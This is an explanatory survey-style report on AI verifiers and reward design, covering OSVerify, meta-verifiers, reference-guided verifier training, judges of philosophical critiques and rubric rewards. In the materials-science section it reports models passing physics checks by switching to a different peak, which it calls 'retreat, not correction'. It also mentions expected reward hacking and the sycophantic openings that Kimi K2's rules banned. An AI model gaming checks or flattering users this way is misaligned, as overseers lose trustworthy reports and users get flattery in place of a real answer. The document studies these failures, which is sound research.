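To test whether confirming an error is easier than finding one, the researchers had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions to research-level problems and, separately, individual proposed errors. They measured both with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item that deserves rejection gets a higher rejection score than one that doesn't. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

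This supports the premise, but the two figures come from different items with different kinds of labels. People labelled the solutions, whereas GPT-6 Astra labelled the proposed errors, so a misjudgement the two models share counts as a success. The second figure also leaves out every error the proposer missed.

The whole system's performance is better evidence. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones. The researchers chose a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for a verifier to judge reliably.

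| Method | Putnam (undergraduate contest) | Hard2Verify (other contests) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 such judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. With about 128,000 tokens per solution, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the wrong Putnam solutions and voting rejected 41.4%, so OSVerify's advantage does not come simply from using more computation. Increasing the vote from 16 judgements to 64 gave no improvement.

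The exact rates are uncertain because the test sets are small. The research-level set has 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for testing. In another test, on Putnam problems, they set the threshold using 100 separate correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 77.6% of wrong solutions and 4% of correct ones, while voting rejected none. OSVerify therefore kept its advantage when the threshold was set on separate solutions, at least for contest problems.

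Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. OpenAI had released 722 such manuscripts on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In each of the 11 papers, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed these mistakes. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This makes OSVerify valuable as a referee, but a filter that rejected papers for such mistakes would have discarded all 11, even though their main results were sound.

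In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), a mathematician who helped build OSVerify, describes two cases in which it found an error that ordinary model reviews missed. The first was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error, but OSVerify found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In the second case, OSVerify found an error that broke a proof after three reviews by other OpenAI systems had found nothing. These cases suggest that how a model searches can matter as much as its general ability. But they are successes reported by the system's developers, without a count of false complaints or missed errors.

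### What the second check cannot add

Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, OSVerify's validator cannot catch an error that the first stage misses. Training the validator brought no gain on Hard2Verify, because the untrained one already confirmed nearly all the errors that the proposer could supply. But combining the validation step with a different search, by a verifier that checks a proof in self-contained blocks, raised the share of wrong solutions rejected at the 5% limit from OSVerify's usual 84.7% to 94.4%.

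The same limit appears outside mathematics. *AndroidFlux* (2026) used one model pass to flag possible errors by AI agents operating phones, and a second pass to check them. The second pass raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% but left recall, the share of actual errors found, essentially unchanged. Recall after both passes ranged from 37.8% to 70.1%, depending on the agent.

The two stages can also miss the same errors, especially since OSVerify normally uses one model for both. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, warns that a claim is not necessarily correct just because a verifier failed to refute it.

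People as well as models overlook missing arguments, which have no line to point to. In Hard2Verify, experts marked every step of each solution, and a solution counted as right if every step was correct. One solution left out half of the required argument, which takes a full page in the official version, but it counted as right until Nie and colleagues re-examined it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found the same weakness in a model that checked whether solutions were complete. In ten of the 13 mistakes that the researchers identified by hand, the model had accepted a solution that omitted an important step.

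OSVerify lets the proposer report that the task is incomplete and name the whole solution as the location of the error. The proposer can do this only when it examines the undivided solution, since any half of a proof would seem to lack something. With two rounds of splitting, the proposer can examine a false sentence three times, as part of the whole, a half and a quarter, but it has only one chance to notice that the proof never addresses a required case.

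Confirming an omission is also harder than confirming a false statement, because the validator has to check that the missing argument doesn't appear elsewhere and isn't routine enough to leave out. That judgment depends partly on convention. On the research-level problems, the validator is instructed to treat a missing derivation as minor, even a difficult one, if the solution gives a coherent route to the result. The same gap would be substantial on Hard2Verify.

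Adding a third level of checking can make matters worse. Suppose the proposer reports a real error in 80% of wrong solutions and a false one in 30% of right ones, making at most one report per solution. A validator confirms 95% of the real errors and 10% of the false ones. A third check with the same rates then reviews what the validator confirmed. The last row instead shows a better proposer, which reports a real error in 90% of wrong solutions but also a false one in 40% of right ones. The number of reviews is calculated for the case where 2% of candidates are right.

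| | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Reviews per right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and validator | 76.0% | 3.0% | 13.1 |
| With a third check | 72.2% | 0.3% | 14.7 |
| With a better proposer instead | 85.5% | 4.0% | 8.4 |

The third check saves nearly all the right solutions that the validator would have lost, but it also dismisses some real errors, so experts have more wrong solutions to read. It would be worth adding if the validator often accepted false complaints, or if losing a right solution did serious harm. A higher-level critic could do more if it could raise new errors as well as dismiss old ones. Wen and colleagues let their critics do both, but Gemma 2 became less likely to recover from a shared error at each higher level.

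## Can trained checking move from mathematics to other fields?

Mathematical proof suits trained verification unusually well. When DeepSeek's researchers built the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, they had:

- a marking scheme that experts accept
- proofs that experts had scored by that scheme
- errors that a reader can point to, such as a division by zero in a particular line
- a way to confirm a reported error with less work than it takes to find one

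Other fields meet these conditions less fully, and a legal memorandum shows where the difficulties arise.

### An illustration: checking a legal memorandum

In an invented case under an invented statute, a tenant wants to recover her deposit, and a model writes a memo for her lawyer. The memo quotes the statute, which gives a landlord 30 days to return a deposit or send a list of deductions. The tenant left on 1 March and the list arrived on 5 April, 35 days later. The model concludes that the landlord was too late to deduct anything and cites a 2019 appeal decision in support. It also advises the tenant to sue for twice the deposit, which the quoted statute allows if the landlord acted in bad faith.

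| Possible error in the memo | What a verifier needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The timeline has the list arriving on 10 April | The memo |
| There is no argument that the landlord acted in bad faith | The memo |
| A recent amendment gives landlords 45 days | The current statute |
| The 2019 decision does not exist | A database of cases |
| The statute exempts landlords whose tenants leave no new address, and the memo omits this | The full statute, and a reason to look for exceptions |
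| The memo describes success as "almost certain" | An experienced lawyer's judgement |

DeepSeek's three scores are easy to apply to legal memos. A sound and complete memo gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5, and one with an error that would reverse the advice gets 0. The wrong date is a minor error because 40 days would also be too late. Overlooking the amendment would reverse the advice, since the landlord had 45 days and took 35. A verifier that reads only the memo can catch the wrong date, but it will miss the amendment unless its training included the current law.

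The phrase "almost certain" is harder to score because competent lawyers may disagree about it. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of whether models can find errors in Chinese criminal judgments, avoids this problem by counting only explicit conflicts with the facts or the statutes as errors, so reasonable variation in the length of a prison sentence doesn't count. This rule makes marking more consistent, but a verifier trained on it learns nothing about the judgement calls that clients often pay lawyers to make.

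The next requirement is a set of expert scores. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students sorted the errors in 480 model outputs about Vietnamese legal texts into nine categories, with two students marking each output independently. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.72, similar to the 0.76 for the experts who graded Olympiad solutions for Ospanov and colleagues, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. People can therefore agree fairly well on what kind of error a legal answer contains, but they may agree less on whether the advice is good.

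Many legal errors can also be traced to specific steps. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test for legal agents, a model judge lists the numbers of the faulty steps. The error categories include jumping from the facts to a judgment without a legal provision, and citing the law inconsistently in different steps. The missing argument about bad faith is a gap of this kind. A meta-verifier can confirm it just by reading the quoted statute and searching the memo for the argument.

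For the amendment and the 2019 decision, both the verifier and the meta-verifier need access to outside records. *LawThinker* (2026) describes a legal agent that checks each step of its research with six tools. Some compare a cited article with an authoritative database, while others use a model to judge questions such as whether a statute is relevant to the facts. The paper argues that the database is needed because a model that invents a statute cannot detect the error unaided, since the error came from its own generation. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that reliable checking in medicine requires authoritative clinical evidence. It also criticises most existing medical verifiers for returning only a score, with little or no explanation.

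A lookup makes it easy to confirm a reported error, even one that can't be detected from the text alone. But a verifier will not look for an exception unless it first identifies that one might apply.

### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Expert scores are expensive in every field. Wu and Raghunathan replace them with reference answers in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026). A model that overlooks an error can often find it when it also sees the correct solution, because it then only has to compare the two. The researchers use this advantage to train a verifier that works without the reference:

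1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. The verifier, called the student, reads the problem and the attempt, and writes a verdict and feedback.
3. The same model, now acting as a teacher, also sees the reference solution. At each point in the student's text, it assigns probabilities to what could come next.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

A second term rewards correct verdicts:

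loss = D(student, teacher) + λ × verdict loss

D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the verdict. The student writes the text itself, which matters because the loop did not improve when the researchers instead trained it to copy feedback that the teacher had written. Their explanation is that a copying student never practises recovering from its own small departures from the teacher's text.

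One test problem defines a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3, ..., 2020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The generator assumed the limit was the plain average of the starting terms and answered 1010. The right answer is 1347, because the later starting terms stay in the running average longer and so count more. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, but the trained one rejected it and identified the false assumption.

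Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, and ran the loop for up to 20 rounds on two sets of about 150 mathematics problems. On the hard set, which the generator solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, accuracy after the last round was 20.6% with the untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On the hardest set, where the generator had failed in all 32 trial attempts, training the verifier roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%. Without verification, Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, reached 17.8% on the hard set and 2.7% on the hardest.

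The researchers then applied the same recipe to problems in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, with a larger effect.

| | Hardest science problems | Hard science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0% | 23.6% |

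These results show that the recipe works in a second field that has reference answers, but they don't establish that a verifier trained on mathematics can check science, or that the recipe works where nobody knows the answer. Both the training and the scoring relied on known answers, and the teacher needs a full reference solution for every training problem. Part of the gain may also depend on the form of the questions. If the generator keeps picking the same wrong option out of four, telling it only that the answer is wrong gives it a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly next time.

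In mathematics, better feedback improved the generator's accuracy even when every verdict was correct. The researchers tested this by giving the generator correct verdicts throughout and varying only the feedback. On the hard set, feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

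The trained verifier's feedback still contains errors. In a problem about a slow watch, the verifier marked the solution's figure of 140 hours as wrong, then calculated the correct figure as 140 hours. It was right to reject the solution, because the final answer was wrong, but the reason it gave was false.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan next trained a generator to use the feedback, a procedure they call verifier-in-the-loop training. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. The generator attempts a problem, receives feedback from the fixed verifier and revises its solution over several rounds. It earns a reward if its final answer matches the reference answer.

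The generator's first attempts improved, although it could have learned to write them carelessly and rely on the verifier to find the mistakes. Without the verifier, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same amount of extra RLVR brought no gain. With the verifier, accuracy on the hardest set reached 27.3% by the last round, compared with 16.1% for the generator given extra RLVR.

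A further comparison shows how much of this depended on the trained verifier. The figures combine both sets of problems.

| Further training after RLVR | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

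The generator's own feedback accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained at the first attempt. Most of that improvement therefore came from practice at revising, and the trained verifier mattered more in later rounds. This is encouraging for fields without worked solutions, because a generator that checks itself doesn't need them. But training still rewarded every version for matching a known final answer.

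With equal computation, the original model and the model trained in the loop did better by revising one solution than by writing several and choosing among them. The generator trained only by RLVR did better by writing several, because it had been trained to get the first answer right but not to use criticism.

Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to code and open-ended reasoning, and suggest multiple references as one possible source of training. The tenant's memo might need several references, because a teacher with only one lawyer's memo for comparison might object to every harmless difference in argument.

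### A meta-verifier that made little difference

Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's approach of rewarding the verifier partly for how well a meta-verifier grades its feedback. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 instead. Adding this grade to the reward had little effect on accuracy in the mathematics loop.

The result is evidence against the idea that any strong general model can supply a useful reward for feedback. It is much weaker evidence against DeepSeek's method, because DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on expert ratings and GPT-5.2, the stand-in here, had no such training. DeepSeek's verifier also checked proofs, while the verifier in this experiment checked solutions to problems with final answers.

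The verifier's size may also have mattered. If an 8-billion-parameter model almost never finds the real flaw in a hard problem, nearly all its analyses deserve the same low grade, so the reward gives it little direction. A teacher that has seen the solution can still direct it towards the flaw.

GPT-5.2 may also have lacked information that a meta-verifier needs. Kong and colleagues had some success with a meta-verifier that had expert notes on each proof.

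### Checking judgements in general domains

DeepSeek's researchers had tried a second check on general questions before they built DeepSeekMath-V2. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a judge that writes its own criteria for a question, critiques each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10. The judge repeats this up to 32 times, and the system selects the response with the highest total score. Some judgements are poor, so a second model, the meta reward model or "meta RM", rates each one, and only the better half count towards the total.

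Suppose the judge compares responses A and B four times and scores them 8 and 6, 7 and 6, 6 and 5, and 3 and 9. B wins 26 to 24 because of the last judgement. If the meta RM rates the first two judgements highest, only those count, and A wins 15 to 12.

Across four benchmarks, the judge's average score was 67.9 with one judgement, 71.0 with 32, and 72.8 with 32 and the meta RM. Using the meta RM to filter only eight judgements gave a score of 72.0, which was higher than counting all 32 without filtering.

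The meta RM does a different job from DeepSeek's later meta-verifier. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict whether the top choice in a judgement matches the response labelled best in the training data. A judgement with the right choice but bad reasoning therefore counts as good. The method needs preference labels instead of expert ratings of feedback, which makes it easier to apply to new fields, but it does not check whether individual criticisms are true.

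Some later systems compare the judge's reasons with a person's. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that evaluates the short explanations users see with recommendations. When the judge fails an explanation, a meta-judge decides whether its reason agrees with a human rater's. On 300 pairs of reasons, the meta-judge's decisions matched those of trained raters 98.6% of the time. This is an easy version of meta-verification because the meta-judge is given the human's reason.

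Second checks have done worse without such help. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), a system looked for places where software and its documentation disagree, and a model then judged whether each finding was genuine. Human reviewers reached a majority on 22 findings, and the model agreed with the majority on 15. Approving every finding would have matched the majority just as often, since it judged 15 of them genuine. The reviewers' votes split 24 to 24 over ten findings about navigation and screens, so it was unclear what counted as a genuine error there.

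A second model can add its own mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined 1,995 false alarms from models that reviewed other models' work. A keyword search traced 187 of them to the reviewer's own assumptions, mostly claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. The reviewers' severity labels only weakly indicated whether a finding was correct, since they marked 70.0% of their correct findings and 54.7% of their false alarms as major or critical.

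Looking up sources does not guarantee better judgements either. *CompareDR* (2026) tested a judge of long research reports with and without a checker that compares a report's claims with its sources. The judge agreed with human preferences in 69 of 80 cases with or without the checker. The checker helped settle some individual points, such as whether a piece of evidence concerned the right equipment, but it also misread sources, confused publication years and marked reports down because it could not open a source. Overall preference may be too coarse to show a gain in factual accuracy.

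A meta-verifier that has only the judge's explanation is poorly placed to detect wrong judgements, because they often come with coherent explanations. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people tried to infer the verdict from a model judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that models judging other models mostly check internal consistency, and that additional layers of judging have limited value because the models have similar biases.

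It may help to have the verifier point at an error instead of describing it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies DeepSeek's meta-verification reward to a model that checks images. Training worked much better when the verifier drew a box around the faulty region than when it explained the fault in words. A box gives the second check a definite place to look, and quoting the faulty sentence could do the same in a legal memo. An objection to an argument as a whole has no single place to point to.

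### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophy lacks even an agreed way to find the right answer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Their examples include ethics, consciousness and free will. Questions about how to manage the risks of advanced AI are often conceptual too.

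In the LMCA dataset, experts rate critiques of a position instead of the position itself. Experts disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. But they can agree that an objection about infinite well-being is nearly irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases. The dataset therefore shows each critique together with the text it attacks. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target, how correct and clear it is, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it keeps to a single issue. They also give an overall rating.

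One position in the dataset is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This fails because the premise is only about what someone believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0 to 0.05. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

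Both critiques reject the argument, so a verifier scored only on its verdict would get the same score for either. Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique a score of 0.9. In a long, orderly analysis, it praised the critique for noticing the hidden "ought" but did not check whether a report of a belief is itself a moral claim.

Experts in philosophy agree more than one might expect, though not perfectly. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, their ratings differed by an average of 0.139 on a measure that combines the separate ratings, while GPT-5's differed from Cooper's by 0.208. In a separate test, four to six people rated 52 critiques and then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, which narrowed nearly all the large ones to within 0.3. On one critique, raters with opposite views of the conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the argument was.

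Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the meaning of a text, another how compelling an imagined example was, and the last whether the author had already taken the objection into account. Judging arguments therefore makes the task less subjective but still requires interpretation. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the version the paper describes, so a model trained on these ratings would learn mainly her judgement.

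Longer reasoning has helped less here than in mathematics. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a thinking mode and found small differences in both directions. Their best guess is that training on mathematics and code does not generalise to conceptual questions. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 judged responses less accurately than a smaller model trained on examples of judging.

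### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. It makes up 60% of the index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings.

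The other 40% comes from two tests of equal weight. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including situations in which someone can predict a model's choices or a model interacts with copies of itself. These questions have right answers. ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. For example, a model should not assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand. A consistency test needs no reference answers, but a model can pass it with beliefs that are consistent and false.

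The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100 on the index. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the highest possible index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100, or about 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Progress is uneven, as Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, while the tests without right answers leave the most room for improvement.

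### A judge trained on expert ratings

LMCA can also supply training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert rating of a critique as a single digit, without reasoning first. This doesn't require written examples of good reasoning, which take experts much longer to produce than ratings. Training rewarded digits near the expert's rating as well as the exact one, because the ratings are uncertain.

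The researchers measured how often the judge ranks two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs with clearer differences in quality. For example, if the experts rate two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, reversing them adds an error of 0.7. Training reduced the average error on new critiques in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the researchers also trained for longer.

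| | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longest training used only 262 critiques. It is encouraging that so few ratings could halve the error, because many fields could collect that many.

Most of the judge's improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts had rated 58 critiques written by models and 42 written by people at 0.1 or less. Before training, the judge gave 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones a score of at least 0.9. After training, it scored none of them that high.

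The untrained judge may have scored critiques highly for fluent, confident writing rather than good argument. But the model-written critiques were also harder cases, because LMCA deliberately includes some that misled earlier judges. The trained judge could have improved by learning to give lower scores to text in a model's style, so the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. After three passes, the Mandarin results were less consistent, and the trained judge did worse than the original in two of the five divisions.

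These tests make it unlikely that the judge merely memorised wording. It might still rely on features that rewriting doesn't change, such as a type of objection that is usually weak in this dataset. Nobody had yet used the judge as a training reward when the researchers reported these results, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Unfamiliar kinds of error

Rewriting a critique changes its wording but not its argument, whereas a verifier moved to another field will also meet kinds of error absent from its training. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning in multimodal models*, tested this more directly. They wrote programs that check a model's claims about materials against six kinds of physical constraint. One program tests whether a crystal could produce an X-ray peak at the claimed angle, and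 another tests whether a claimed size is possible given the scale bar in a microscope image. The programs labelled 2,152 pieces of model reasoning without human help, and the researchers trained a small verifier to predict these labels from the text alone.

On new examples of the kinds of constraint it was trained on, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then trained it on five of the six kinds and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each kind. The six scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and none was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of comparisons.

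Kurban and colleagues retracted the study's initial claim of transfer to one unfamiliar constraint, magnetism. The score had been 0.867, but the training and test data both contained reasoning about the same materials. When the team separated the materials properly, the score fell to 0.503. Tests of verifiers in other fields also need to keep training and test cases separate, because a verifier may recognise a familiar case without having learned to check it.

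The verifier had only half a billion parameters, so a larger one might transfer better. When the microscope-image constraint was left out of its training, the verifier scored 0.53 on that constraint, while an untrained model judge scored 0.735. On constraints the verifier had been trained on, the untrained judge did no better than chance. The test of the trained judge of philosophical arguments was easier, because its training and test critiques came from the same collection.

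Kurban and colleagues also used the checking programs in a revision loop. When a program found a violation, they showed the model which constraint the claim broke and let it revise up to twice. The share of claims that passed rose by 10 to 27 percentage points across four models. The models did not improve when asked to double-check their work without this feedback.

A claim could pass the check without being correct. The program for X-ray patterns accepts any angle within half a degree of a real peak, so a model can satisfy it by switching to a different peak. By a stricter standard, only 29.8% of the final claims about X-ray peaks were right, and 9.9% of those about another kind of spectrum. The researchers conclude that most of the gain was "retreat, not correction". These figures do not show how much of the gain was retreat, because some claims had passed the check without being accurate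 before revision.

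## Can written criteria take the place of a reference answer?

A program can test a claim against a physical constraint only if someone can express the constraint in code. For most other work, developers write a rubric in ordinary language and have a model check whether an answer meets its criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, independent of one another and checkable. Some criteria are graded scales for qualities such as clarity, and others are yes/no questions about single facts. Either kind may apply to the final answer or to each step of the reasoning.

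Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. Expert time is scarce, so researchers often have a language model write them instead. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise, used to train a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained each grade. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the resulting scores against the experts' grades before using them in training.

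### Turning criteria into a reward

In the most common design, a judge model reads the question and the answer and decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the answer should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

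If penalties push the result below 0, the reward is 0.

For example, in one medical question from the training data that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Rubrics as Rewards*, the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total requirement of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

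Suppose a model calculates the 780 mEq correctly, recommends giving all of it within four hours and mentions no risk. The full rubric has seven criteria, and these are four of them.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | No | 0 |
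| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risks of rapid correction | −1 | Yes | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 14, so the reward is (5 − 1) / 14, or 0.29. That is high for dangerous advice, because the penalty subtracts only one point from the five the model gets for the formula.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula. It awards points for avoiding an undesirable feature and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the same answer gets 5/15, or 0.33. This choice makes little difference under GRPO. For any one rubric, the second score is the first multiplied by a constant, plus another constant, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. Training differs only when penalties outweigh the points earned, because the first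 formula then gives every such answer a reward of 0.

Partial credit matters more, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts at a question will all fail 43% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward gives these eight failures the same score, but a rubric may still rank them. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, rewards differed within 44% of groups with their graded reward, but within only 6.5% with a right-or-wrong reward. The graded reward improved the search results by at most 6% to 7%.

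The reward also depends on how accurately the judge marks each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed on 82.9% of criteria for medical questions and 75.8% for scientific ones. In most of its mistakes, it gave credit that the answer had not earned.

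### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Larger OpenAI models had written a separate rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and the scores served as rewards for GRPO training. In one version, the reward was a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In another, GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked slightly better overall, and the researchers suggest that fixed weights are hard to tune.

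Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, relative to training with a judge that gave ratings without any criteria. GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model during training and graded its HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that judge's errors. GPQA-Diamond has known answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the model itself improved.

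Another experiment separated the effect of the criteria from that of the reference answers. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with neither criteria nor reference | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
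| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Criteria written without a reference were about as useful as a reference without criteria, and using both raised the score by about 4 points. Written criteria can therefore provide much of the benefit of a reference answer, at least on a test that is itself scored by criteria. Criteria from a better author were also more useful. Without references, GPT-4o's criteria led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result for human criteria, while those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.9%.

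Other details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. Removing all the penalties left the score unchanged at 37.2%, and removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the penalties had no effect because it is hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. A short general list, with items such as "the response is concise", also did worse than criteria written for each question.

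### How the answer comes back

One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric states the dose, so whoever wrote it had to know the answer. Rubrics like this are useful because they give partial credit for parts of a reference answer, but someone still has to supply that answer.

The dependence on known answers can be harder to see. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 solves each problem several times, and the known answer is used to separate the sound attempts from the flawed ones. GPT-5 then writes criteria describing the differences between the two groups. The four criteria of Bansal and colleagues contain no answers, but another part of their reward checks whether the search results include a known answer.

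Some criteria work without a reference answer. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposed criteria for its own reasoning, and in one experiment it was rewarded only for meeting them. Its accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose during training, while random rewards brought no improvement, so the criteria must have contained some useful information. The researchers could establish this only because the test problems had reference answers.

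Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used known answers more indirectly when it trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 wrote several responses, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs. Its criteria included general qualities such as clarity and relevance, and human annotators wrote others for particular tasks. Rules also prohibited specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the response was good. The critic could weigh the criteria against its own judgement.

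Moonshot kept updating the critic during training with results from tasks that a program could check, so that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to open-ended ones. Cooper and colleagues' results on philosophical arguments give some reason to doubt that it does.

Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K2's criteria may also have led the critic to favour confident responses to uncertain questions, because they penalised disclaimers and rewarded a single clear answer. A sentence such as "this may not be accurate" could count against a response even if it was true.

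### Separate scores or comparisons?

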